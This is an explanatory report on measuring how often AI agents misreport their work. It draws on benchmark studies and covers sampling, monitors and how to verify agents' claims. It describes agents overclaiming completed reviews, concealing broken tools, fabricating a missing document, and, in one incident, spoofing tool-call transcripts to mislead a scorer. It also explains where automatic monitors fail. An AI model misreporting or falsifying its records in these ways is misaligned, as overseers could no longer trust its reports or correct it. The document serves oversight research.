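# Estimating how often AI agents misreport their own actions when only some reports are verified

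## What counts as a misreport and which rate to estimate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools to open files, run commands, edit records and send messages. When it stops, it writes a report for its overseer, the person or organisation answerable for the work, who often has little other evidence of what the agent did. Some of these reports are false, and few overseers can check every one, so they check some and estimate the rate of false reports among the rest. The estimate depends heavily on what they count as a misreport and what total they divide by.

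*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs, each in its own file. The agent reported that it had read all 240 files in full, but the log of its tool calls contains text from only one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, given the same task, also reported reading all 240, and its log contains text from every file. The two claims are nearly identical, so a reader needs the logs to tell them apart.

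To count such cases, an overseer must keep three records separate. The *report* is what the agent says about its actions or about whether a task is complete. The *ground truth* is what the agent actually did, according to evidence that doesn't depend on its word, such as a tool log or the state of a database. The third record is the verdict of a *monitor*, an automatic check that flags reports as suspicious. The monitor is often another language model, and it takes few resources to run but can be wrong. *Verification* is the more resource-intensive check that establishes the ground truth for one report.

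A monitor's verdict is not a reliable substitute for the truth. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims, monitors' verdicts and actual outcomes in simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Language models judging whether the agent had completed the task gave higher scores to agents that closed confidently, whatever the outcome. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge identified the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

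Wording does carry some information. Simple classifiers that Advani trained on word patterns reached about 83% on the same measure. But they learned from conversations whose outcomes the benchmark had already checked against the database. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the figure fell to between 66% and 70%. The classifiers therefore still depended on verified outcomes, and did better when those outcomes came from the same kind of task.

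The same point holds for totals. Suppose a company's agents file 20,000 task reports in a month, 18,000 "done" and 2,000 "not done". The totals would be the same whether there were no misreports or all 18,000 "done" reports were false. The company can't use a monitor's flags to determine how many reports are false until it knows how often the monitor errs, and it must verify some reports to learn that.

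### Fixing the definition and the unit

A *misreport* is a report that the ground truth contradicts. It is an *overclaim* if the agent says something was done when it was not, and an *underclaim* if the agent says something was not done when it was.

Whether a log contradicts a report depends on the standard applied, and reasonable standards differ. GPT-5.6-sol's log shows text from all 240 proof files but only 57% of their lines. Smyth and colleagues count a file as read once the agent has received a single line unique to that file, so the agent's report that it read every file passes. If "read" meant every line, the same report would be an overclaim. The lenient rule gives a lower count of overclaims, but each one is hard to dispute. Either rule is defensible if the overseer writes it down before checking starts.

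*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition than this report. It labels a claim "unfaithful" if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the agent's records establish. For example, an agent repairing an audio player said that a particular component carried no audio data, although nothing it had observed isolated that component as the cause of the silence. The claim might be true, so this report would not count it as a misreport. The paper's rates should therefore be somewhat higher than rates that count only contradictions.

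Counting a report as a misreport does not imply that the agent intended to deceive. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command because each block began with a comment. The agent may have misread its own code. Research on lying needs separate evidence about what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. An overseer who compares reports with logs has no evidence of what the agent believed, so a high misreport rate does not by itself show deception.

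The overseer must also choose whether to count by claim, action or whole task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. That is one error in 15, or about 7%, when counted by file, but one false report out of one when counted by report.

The misreport rate depends on whether it is counted per report or per claim. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports, or 37%. They also tested a detector on 2,356 individual claims from 409 of these reports, and the detector's published accuracy figures imply that about 484 of the claims, or 20.5%, were unfaithful. An agent that writes longer reports has more chances to make an unfaithful claim, so it can have a higher rate per report than another agent even if its rate per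 claim is no higher.

Unfaithful claims also cluster within reports. Reports contained just under six claims on average, and 20.5% of claims were unfaithful. If each claim had that chance independently, roughly three quarters of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual figure is half that, because 100 of the 162 affected reports contained two or more. Ten claims from one report are therefore weaker evidence than ten claims from ten reports. When Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their detector's advantage over a simpler one, they resampled whole reports and kept each report's claims together.

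The invented company uses the task as its unit and counts only the agent's claim about whether it completed the task. This is a coarse choice. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection created four to-do files, as it reported, but gave the new total as 14 when it was 10. The company would count such a report as accurate. It also leaves out actions that an agent took but never mentioned.

### Three overclaiming rates from one table

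If the company verified all 20,000 reports, it would obtain this table:

| | Task done | Task not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported "done" | 17,260 (accurate) | 740 (overclaims) | 18,000 |
| Agent reported "not done" | 100 (underclaims) | 1,900 (accurate) | 2,000 |
| Total | 17,360 | 2,640 | 20,000 |

In the 1,900 tasks in the lower middle cell, the agent failed to do the work but reported the failure accurately. A company that scored agents only on whether they finished the task would treat these cases the same as the 740 overclaims, even though the overseer learned of the failure from the agent's report without having to check.

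The 740 overclaims yield three different rates, depending on the denominator:

- **3.7% of all reports** (740 of 20,000). This answers how much false completion enters the company's records in a month, which is what a manager needs to forecast rework.
- **4.1% of "done" reports** (740 of 18,000). This answers how likely a "done" report is to be false, which matters to someone deciding whether to rely on one.
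- **28% of tasks not done** (740 of 2,640). This answers how often an agent reports completion when it has not completed the task, and it comes closest to describing the agent's reporting behaviour.

The 3.7% figure depends both on how often agents fail to finish tasks and on how they report those failures. Agents left 13.2% of tasks unfinished and called 28% of those done, and 13.2% times 28% is 3.7%. If a new model halved the number of unfinished tasks to 1,320 but still called 28% of them done, overclaims would fall to 370, or about 1.9% of all reports. The 28% rate is therefore the one to use for judging whether an agent's reporting has become more reliable.

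That rate is also the hardest to obtain. The company can get the totals of 20,000 and 18,000 directly from the reports, but it does not know that 2,640 tasks remained undone, because that number includes the undiscovered overclaims and excludes the undiscovered underclaims. To estimate it, the company also has to verify some "not done" reports. If it assumed all 2,000 of those reports were correct, it would get a rate of 740 of 2,740, or 27%, and the error is small here only because underclaims are rare.

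Underclaims can also hide overclaims in the totals. Agents reported 90% of tasks as done and the true figure is 86.8%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. But there are 840 misreports of both kinds, or 4.2% of all reports. The gap is smaller than the misreport rate because the 100 underclaims cancel out 100 of the overclaims.

Published figures vary in the same way. Advani counted 616 false successes, which make up 35.6% of the 1,730 failed conversations and about 6.2% of all 9,876. Both percentages are correct, but comparing one agent's share of failed conversations with another's share of all conversations would be a serious mistake. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use another denominator in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 real coding sessions. They found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes of misalignment, and they recorded an episode only where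 a developer corrected the agent or objected. The figure is a share of complaints, so it can rise just because other complaints become rarer. In their data, the overall rate of misalignment fell over time while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew.

### Monitors, random samples and uncertainty

Four measures describe how well a monitor separates misreports from accurate reports. Suppose 10 of 100 reports are misreports, and the monitor flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 accurate ones. Its *sensitivity* (also called recall), the share of misreports it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of accurate reports it leaves unflagged, is 81 of 90, or 90%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged reports that are misreports, is 8 of 17, or 47%. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.7. When J is zero, the monitor flags the same share of misreports as of accurate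 reports, so its flags carry no information.

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common misreports are, even when the monitor stays the same. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to gathering evidence for medical tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half of 1,000 people have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct. If 5% have it, the test correctly flags 45 people and wrongly flags 190, so only 19% of positive results are correct. An overseer whose agents misreport a few percent of the time should likewise expect many false alarms from a monitor that looked precise on a test set where half the reports were misreports.

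The number of flags does not measure the number of misreports either, because an overseer can set Advani's detector to flag any share of the same set of conversations. When it flags 5% of them, it catches 51% of false successes with a precision of 72%. When it flags 20%, it catches 89%, but precision drops to 31%.

To estimate the rate, the overseer checks a *verified subsample* of reports, and the safest way to choose it is at random. In a simple *random sample*, every report has the same chance of selection, so the sample resembles the whole except for chance differences. Reports that users complain about may not resemble the whole. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had let them down, then showed them written scenarios of various failures and asked which they had experienced. How often users recalled a type of failure unprompted had almost no correlation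 with how many said they had experienced it when shown the scenario. The same was true of how often Reddit users posted about it. Users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The scenario answers also rely on memory and come from only 14 to 17 people per type, but the mismatch is reason enough not to treat complaints as a representative sample.

Even with random sampling, the number of misreports in a sample varies by chance. In the invented company, where 4.2% of reports are misreports, one random sample of 100 reports might contain two misreports and another might contain seven. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If an overseer verifies 100 reports and finds 4 misreports, the estimate is 4% and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. With 40 misreports in 1,000 reports, the estimate is still 4%, but the interval narrows to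 between 3.0% and 5.4%. The 95% means that if many overseers drew their own samples and calculated an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

To check their own data this way, Tang and colleagues drew 200 of their 16,118 episodes at random and had two experts review each one. They estimated that 93% were genuine, with a 95% interval from 89% to 96%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the experts had made the same mistakes, or if someone had picked the 200 episodes by hand, the interval would have been just as narrow, but the true share could have been well outside it.

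## Misreporting rates found when every run was checked

An overseer who plans to verify a sample of reports needs a rough misreport rate in advance, because the rate determines how many misreports the sample is likely to contain. Several research groups have measured such rates in settings where they knew the ground truth for every run, meaning each attempt at a task. They logged each file the agent opened, compared a database with the state it should have reached, or gave agents tasks that they had made impossible. Most of the groups calculated misreports as a share of the tasks that agents left undone, so their figures are the same kind of rate as the invented company's 28%.

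### Overclaims among unfinished tasks

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs. Agents had to audit a billing service for security flaws, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each job involved between 100 and 519 files. Twelve models each attempted every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The jobs were long but feasible, since even the largest collection of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

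In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Only the 409 explicit claims count as overclaims, because an omission makes no claim that can be checked against the log. In one such omission, during a release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

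Whether omissions count as misreporting can change which model looks better. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 10% of its incomplete runs, against 59% for Claude Opus 5. But in another 66%, Grok made no explicit overclaim and still didn't disclose that the work was incomplete. Opus had no runs of this kind. Counting omissions therefore raises Grok's rate to 76% and leaves Opus's at 59%.

The file counts use the lenient rule described earlier, which counts a file as read if the agent or a subagent (a second agent to which the main one hands part of the work) read at least one line unique to that file. Seeing only the filename is not enough. Under a strict rule requiring every unique line, many more reviews would be incomplete, since only 19.3% of runs read them all. The 52.8% could then rise or fall, because the strict rule would add runs to both the denominator and the overclaims.

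Logs show what an agent opened, but what it wrote still needs interpreting. Smyth and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, for this and repeated each of the 774 judgements eight times. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most of the splits were between an overclaim and an omission. The combined figure of 80.4% is therefore more stable than the 52.8%. However, repetition only tests consistency and would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

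The main limitation is the choice of jobs. There are only five, and more runs of each would not add variety. Simpler file collections did not reliably produce overclaims, so the researchers made the collections larger and scattered the evidence across files. They did most of this design work with Claude Opus as the test subject, which may have biased the results against that model. Because the rates come from demanding reviews, they are probably too high for routine work.

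Advani measured something similar in customer-service conversations from eight models. The tau2-bench benchmark identified failed conversations by comparing the final state of each database with the correct one. Advani called a failure a "false success" if the agent's closing message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and didn't admit failure. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom. The pooled rate of 35.6% therefore doesn't match the rate in any of the three domains, and it would be higher if the benchmark had fewer telecom conversations.

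In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain and produced only 15 false successes. Telecom could also differ from the other domains in some unrelated way.

The labels are also uncertain. In 361 failures the closing message matched both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani counted these as ambiguous. If all of them were false successes, the pooled rate would be 56%. The phrase-matching rule doesn't check the action the agent named, so it could count an agent that truthfully reported a refund but made some other mistake as a false success. A human reviewer read 100 of the labelled false successes in full and confirmed 92.

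Advani's highest rate, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, shopping and payments. A coding agent ends each report by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani started with 8,190 runs from four agent designs, but dropped two designs that never wrote "fail". Those designs overclaim whenever they report on a failed task, so their "success" carries no information. Advani also dropped runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. This left 1,879 failed tasks, of which agents had marked 1,425 as successes.

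The second exclusion left out 1,042 runs with no status from the two remaining designs. If all of those tasks failed, which seems likely for agents that stopped midway, false successes were 49% of failures instead of 76%. By Advani's counts, 71% of the two designs' 2,014 "success" entries were false, which is the rate that matters to someone reading such an entry. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in OverclaimBench, so these percentages are not a good guide to current agents.

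### Tasks that the researchers made impossible

Establishing which tasks remain undone is usually the expensive part. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, avoided it by sabotaging the tasks. They gave 11 models 200 tasks of five types:

- The agent must answer from a file, but its file-reading tool is broken.
- The file opens but does not contain the information needed.
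- The file does not open, and a readable file with a similar name sits beside it.
- The agent must download a document and then analyse it, but has no download tool.
- The document to download does not exist.

An honest agent would say what had gone wrong. With the broken reading tool, agents failed to do so in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. With the uninformative file, the average was 76.4%. When the document did not exist, agents concealed this in 60.7% of cases. In 45.0% of cases, they invented the document and saved it under the requested name without indicating that it was synthetic.

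These rates count silence as well as false claims, so the comparable figure from OverclaimBench is 80.4%, not 52.8%. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5, but it had to answer only fairly simple questions, such as whether the response mentioned a read failure. The design cleanly measures how agents report a failure once it has happened, but it doesn't estimate how often tools break in ordinary work, so an overseer can't use the 62.5% figure to work out the misreporting rate across all reports.

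### What moves the rate

The type of task can matter as much as the model. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 concealed the problem in 72.5% of tasks with a missing download tool but in none of those where the document did not exist. In AppWorld, Advani found that false successes made up 88% of reported failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The share was 94.5% in a music app and 65% in a shopping app, where tasks more often require an order or a payment. A company's misreporting rate could therefore change if its agents take on a different mix of work, even if the agents stay the same.

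Instructions also affect how often agents conceal failures. Guo and colleagues tested three models with high rates of concealment without requiring them to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. The share of failures that were concealed fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also reduced concealment, but between 25% and 50% of failures remained concealed.

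At a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues reported that they had also tested a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With it, concealment fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. An overseer who changes a prompt template or adds a tool should therefore treat any earlier estimate as out of date.

A delegation experiment in OverclaimBench illustrates why the denominator matters. Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the five jobs, instructing them either to use subagents for substantial parts of the work or to use none. Each condition had 600 runs.

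| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Explicit overclaims, share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Overclaims and omissions, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Overclaiming per run fell by more than half with subagents. The percentages imply 207 overclaims without subagents and 98 with them. If agents had kept overclaiming in 60.5% of incomplete reviews, there would have been about 118. So about four fifths of the improvement came from agents finishing more reviews, and the rest from a lower rate of overclaiming when reviews were incomplete. Agents also disclosed gaps less often, as the last row shows. Delegation would reduce the number of false reports reaching an overseer, but it would not make an agent's claim about completeness much more trustworthy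 when its review is incomplete.

### Overclaims and missed defects

A false claim to have read everything might be harmless if the agent had read everything that mattered. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as full payment-card numbers stored in a database or an invalid step in a proof. They recorded in advance which lines an agent would need to read to find each defect.

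Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%. That comparison is partly unfair, because admissions were especially common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission also warns the reader that the agent may have missed defects.

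Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others. Overclaiming what was read does not itself cause a miss, but it removes the warning that would prompt someone to look again. Even agents that accurately claimed to have opened every file missed about a third of the defects.

### How well automatic judges recognised false success

If a cheap monitor could reliably identify false reports, an overseer would need far less verification. Advani's best judge picked the false success out of a pair 64% of the time, which is equivalent to an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. None of the five language models that Advani tested exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given the full task specification, including the actions that the agent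 should have taken.

Confident closing messages misled the judges most when Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, well below chance, which means the judges were more suspicious of honest agents than of agents that falsely claimed success. The best judge reached its AUROC of 0.64 only when Advani hid the agent's closing message.

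The simple word-pattern detectors scored about 0.83 on tasks not in their training data. In AppWorld, where the input was only a list of the agent's software calls, a detector scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. That test covered only false successes and admitted failures, so the 0.95 does not show that the detector can tell a false success from a real one.

One of Advani's comparisons overstates the gap between the detector and the best judge. When each flags 10% of conversations, the detector reportedly catches 72% of false successes and the judge 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and nearly half of the judge's. On the judge's set, even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of conversations could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common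 false successes are, and the detector still scores clearly higher on it.

Newer judges can do much better on some tasks. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra records of real coding work and a guide to the common kinds of unfaithful claim. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Without the guide, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share errors with the model, which would inflate its scores. Advani's judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may score higher than they did.

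### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmarks do not show how often agents misreport in everyday use. Neither does the largest collection of real sessions, because Tang and colleagues had no ground truth for most of what the agents reported. Their figure of 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected, not of all 20,574 sessions.

By a rough calculation, the percentage corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect 17.7% of sessions if each came from a different session. The actual share of sessions with at least one misreport could be well below 17.7%, because some sessions may contain several episodes, or well above it, because the count leaves out misreports that no developer noticed or mentioned.

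The 37% that Yang and colleagues found is closer to what an overseer needs, because they checked reports whether or not anyone had complained. They drew 500 sessions at random from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used and took one report from each where they could. After removing reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, they compared the remaining 435 with the agents' records. One would expect a higher figure if developers let many false claims pass. But this figure also includes claims that went beyond the evidence without being shown false, so the difference between the two studies' figures does not measure how many misreports developers overlook.

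Yang and colleagues also warn against treating 37% as the rate for the whole collection, because taking one report per session gives reports from long sessions a smaller chance of selection. All the developers had chosen to publish their logs, and none of the work came from private company code.

### Choosing starting values for a verification plan

The rates differ in what they count as well as in size:

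| Source | Setting | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Five long file reviews | Incomplete reviews that the agent called complete | 52.8% (10% to 74% by model) |
| Advani | Airline and retail service | Failed conversations that ended in a claim of success | 45% to 48% |
| Advani | Telecom service | Failed conversations that ended in a claim of success | 3% |
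| Advani | AppWorld, filtered | Failed tasks with a status that the agent marked "success" | 75.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Broken file-reading tool | Responses that did not disclose the failure | 62.5% (27.5% to 97.5% by model) |
| Yang and colleagues | Real coding work | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Real coding work | Developer objections that involved inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% |

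Rates range from 3% to 76% even among rows that measure nearly the same thing. Choosing a study that matches only the model or only the kind of task does not solve the problem. GPT-5's rate ranged from 0% to 75% across the tasks set by Guo and colleagues, and in Advani's customer-service data, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

If the invented company used one of these rates to estimate overclaims among its 2,640 unfinished tasks, it would expect 79 in the month at 3% and about 2,000 at 75.8%. The true number is 740. In a random sample of 500 reports, it would expect about two overclaims at the low rate and about 50 at the high one, when it should expect 18 or 19. The company could begin to learn which agents or tasks produce overclaims from 50 cases, but it could learn almost nothing about this from two.

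The company can still use the published rates to test a plan before any checking starts. If the plan would give a usable estimate at both 3% and 76%, the company can proceed with it. If it would do so only at the higher rate, the company should first verify a small random sample of its own reports and use the rate found there instead of the published one.

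## How to establish what the agent actually did

To verify a report, the company can inspect the final state of the system the agent worked on, search the log of the agent's tool calls, re-run tests or calculations on the agent's saved output, or ask a person to review the case. No single kind of evidence is enough to verify every claim. For instance, a payments database can show that a refund exists, but not that the agent confirmed the customer's identity before issuing it.

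### Making a vague claim checkable

Before comparing a claim such as "I checked everything" with a record, an evaluator must define what "everything" covers and what counts as checking. For their file reviews, Smyth and colleagues listed every file in scope and applied the one-unique-line rule described earlier. They counted a claim as false only if the agent explicitly said it had read files in full, at least one of those files was missing from the tool output, and no caveat elsewhere in the report excused the gap.

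A program can then test the claim one file at a time, but a file counts as "checked" even if the agent received only part of it. Among runs in which the agent received something from every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

"Refund complete" also needs to be broken into separate requirements, as Gao (2026) does in *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents that change records. The money must have moved exactly once, the agent must have changed only the authorised order, and if the order's ownership was unclear, the agent must have obtained a trusted answer before acting. An evaluator can check the first two from the final state of the accounts, but needs a log to check the third because it concerns the sequence of events. The case passes only if the evidence shows that every requirement was met. It fails if the evidence shows any violation, even if other evidence is missing.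 Otherwise, it stays unresolved.

### The final state of the environment

The final state is the natural evidence for claims of completion, the only claims the invented company counts. Most of the effort goes into writing the check of that state, which a program can then run on any number of reports with almost no further work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a test environment that judged success by checking a database to see whether an agent had validly carried out two steps. Its builders had to rebuild it three times after finding defects, including one in the check of a time field and another in the replacement for that check.

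State checks often reject work that the agent did correctly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs. In one, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five book recommendations it was asked to find.

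That 15.3% combines two kinds of fault. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker failed to recognise it, which would make an accurate "done" report look like an overclaim. In the other 4.7%, the task was broken. One required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. It is unfair to judge an agent's ability by such a failure, but an agent that reported "done" on an impossible task would still have overclaimed.

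Error rates also varied with the type of check. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on a benchmark that checks specific database fields, but 21.7% were wrong on one that relies partly on matching the text of answers. Twenty-four runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%, but they suggest that companies whose agents edit structured records can more easily establish what those agents did.

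Checks can also pass work that the agent didn't do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that seven of ten agent benchmarks fell short on outcome validity, the requirement that a passing result should mean the agent completed the task. One cause is checking in the wrong place. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user it had booked flights and added them to the user's calendar. The calendar entries existed and showed the reservation as confirmed, so a check of the calendar alone would have passed the report, even though the agent had never verified the booking.

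### Tool logs

Logs can settle claims about actions, such as which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests, and in what order it did things. They are easy to search when the claim includes something specific to look for, but the logs have to be complete. The programs that Smyth and colleagues tested stored subagent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect those records separately and merge them. Without that step, an agent that truthfully reported a subagent's work would have appeared to be overclaiming.

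A log shows that a command ran, but not that it had the effect the agent reported. A value the agent reported may also appear in the log but belong to a different result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers in research papers written by AI agents back to the agents' own files. Of the numbers that lacked support, about four in five appeared somewhere in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers. An overseer who checks a claim that "all tests pass" by searching for a passing test run can make the same mistake, since the agent may have made that run before its last edit.

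### Keeping records beyond the agent's reach

All this assumes that the log is accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that at least 96 contained spoofed tool calls, meaning that the transcript did not match what the agent had done.

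All the spoofing that METR found was small in scale. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators knew about, and more extensive spoofing might have been harder to detect. The agents' written reasoning was about misleading an automated scorer, not people. But a false report could match the spoofed transcript, so an overseer who relied on that transcript would still be misled.

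Reading logs can be expensive when nobody knows in advance what to search for. In this investigation, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days to analyse the extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

The evidence should therefore come from systems that the agent can't write to, such as a payment provider's own ledger or a snapshot taken by a separate process. Gao's system keeps the evidence, the expected answers and the checking program away from the agent. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals any later change. However, an intact record can still be attached to the wrong run or the wrong version of a task, and a fingerprint won't reveal that. When Gao deliberately introduced faults into 48 sets of evidence, the full system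 caught 36 that a fingerprint check missed. Recording every run also helps, since agents may behave differently when they expect a check.

### Re-running the work

If an agent saved its output, the overseer can rerun the tests or calculations on it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this for five agents on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They ran each task's grading program on the saved output and compared the result with the original score. For each agent, between two and nine recorded passes turned out to be failures, and one or two recorded failures were actually passes.

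Having an agent repeat a task shows whether it can do the task, but is poor evidence about its report on the first attempt, because the second attempt may well fail where the first succeeded. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the grader five times on the same output, they got the same verdict every time on all 108 tasks. But when they had the agents repeat 50 of the tasks five times, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a larger set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

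Re-running the grader offline requires saved output and a working copy of the test environment, and Sediqin and colleagues could not do it for 11 of the 108 tasks. A confirmed result also does not establish how the agent obtained it, which *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats as a separate question. In a medical task, GPT-5.6-sol's answer passed both the original grading and the re-run, but the agent had taken the value from the prompt instead of computing it as the task required. If it had reported computing the value, checking the log would have exposed the false claim, but checking the output would not.

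Sediqin and colleagues checked agents' reports of their own work against the re-graded results. They counted a claim of success as false only if the re-run confirmed the failure, so that a grading error would not count against the agent. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, agents claimed success on 25% to 63% of the tasks they had failed, which is the same kind of rate as the company's 28%.

They also divided false claims by how serious they were. A *hard* false claim has a concrete defect behind it, such as a missing file or a wrong value, although the agent reported the work as verified. A *soft* one has no such defect in evidence. Typically, the agent said that all checks had passed when its own figures were already below the required standard. On the 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that they could re-grade, the counts were:

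| Agent | False claims of success | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 2 |

Sonnet made the most false claims overall, but GPT-5.6-sol made the most false hard claims, with Sonnet tied for third. An overseer comparing agents should record the two kinds separately, because a single total can't be split into them later.

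### Human review

Human reviewers are most useful for judgments a program can't make, such as whether an unusual solution meets the request or whether a sentence amounts to a claim of success. They are also the slowest and most expensive option. Current models can do some of this work, but not always well. When Advani tested phrase-matching labels on 200 failed conversations, a human reviewer agreed with the labels on 91.5% of them, but with GPT-5, which had the same definitions, on only 83.5%.

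Reviewers also disagree with each other, and the usual measure of this can mislead. Sediqin and colleagues had two annotators label 40 false claims by GPT-5.6-sol as hard or soft. The annotators agreed on 36 (90%), yet their *kappa*, which adjusts agreement for chance, was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Almost all of the 40 claims were hard. If one annotator labels 38 of them hard and the other 36, they would agree on about 86% even if they assigned those labels at random. The annotators agreed on 90%, which is only 4 of the 14 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 4/14, or 0.29. A version of kappa that assumes both labels are equally common gives 0.80. The 0.29 mostly reflects how few soft claims there were, and four disagreements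 were enough to produce it.

Misreports are also rare, so overseers will run into the same problem. But percentage agreement alone would be misleading. Two reviewers who each condemned 4.2% of the company's reports at random would agree on 92% of them, nearly all because both had cleared the same accurate reports. The full counts are more informative, including how many reports both reviewers condemned and how many only one did.

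### Reports that the evidence cannot settle

Some reports will remain undecided because a log is missing, a system has changed since the run or the claim is too vague. Treating every unconfirmed claim as false can mislabel many that are correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker confirmed 85 of the numbers it examined, and human annotators agreed that 78 of these came from the right source. But the annotators also found a proper source for most of the numbers that the checker had not confirmed (57% in one sample and 72% in another).

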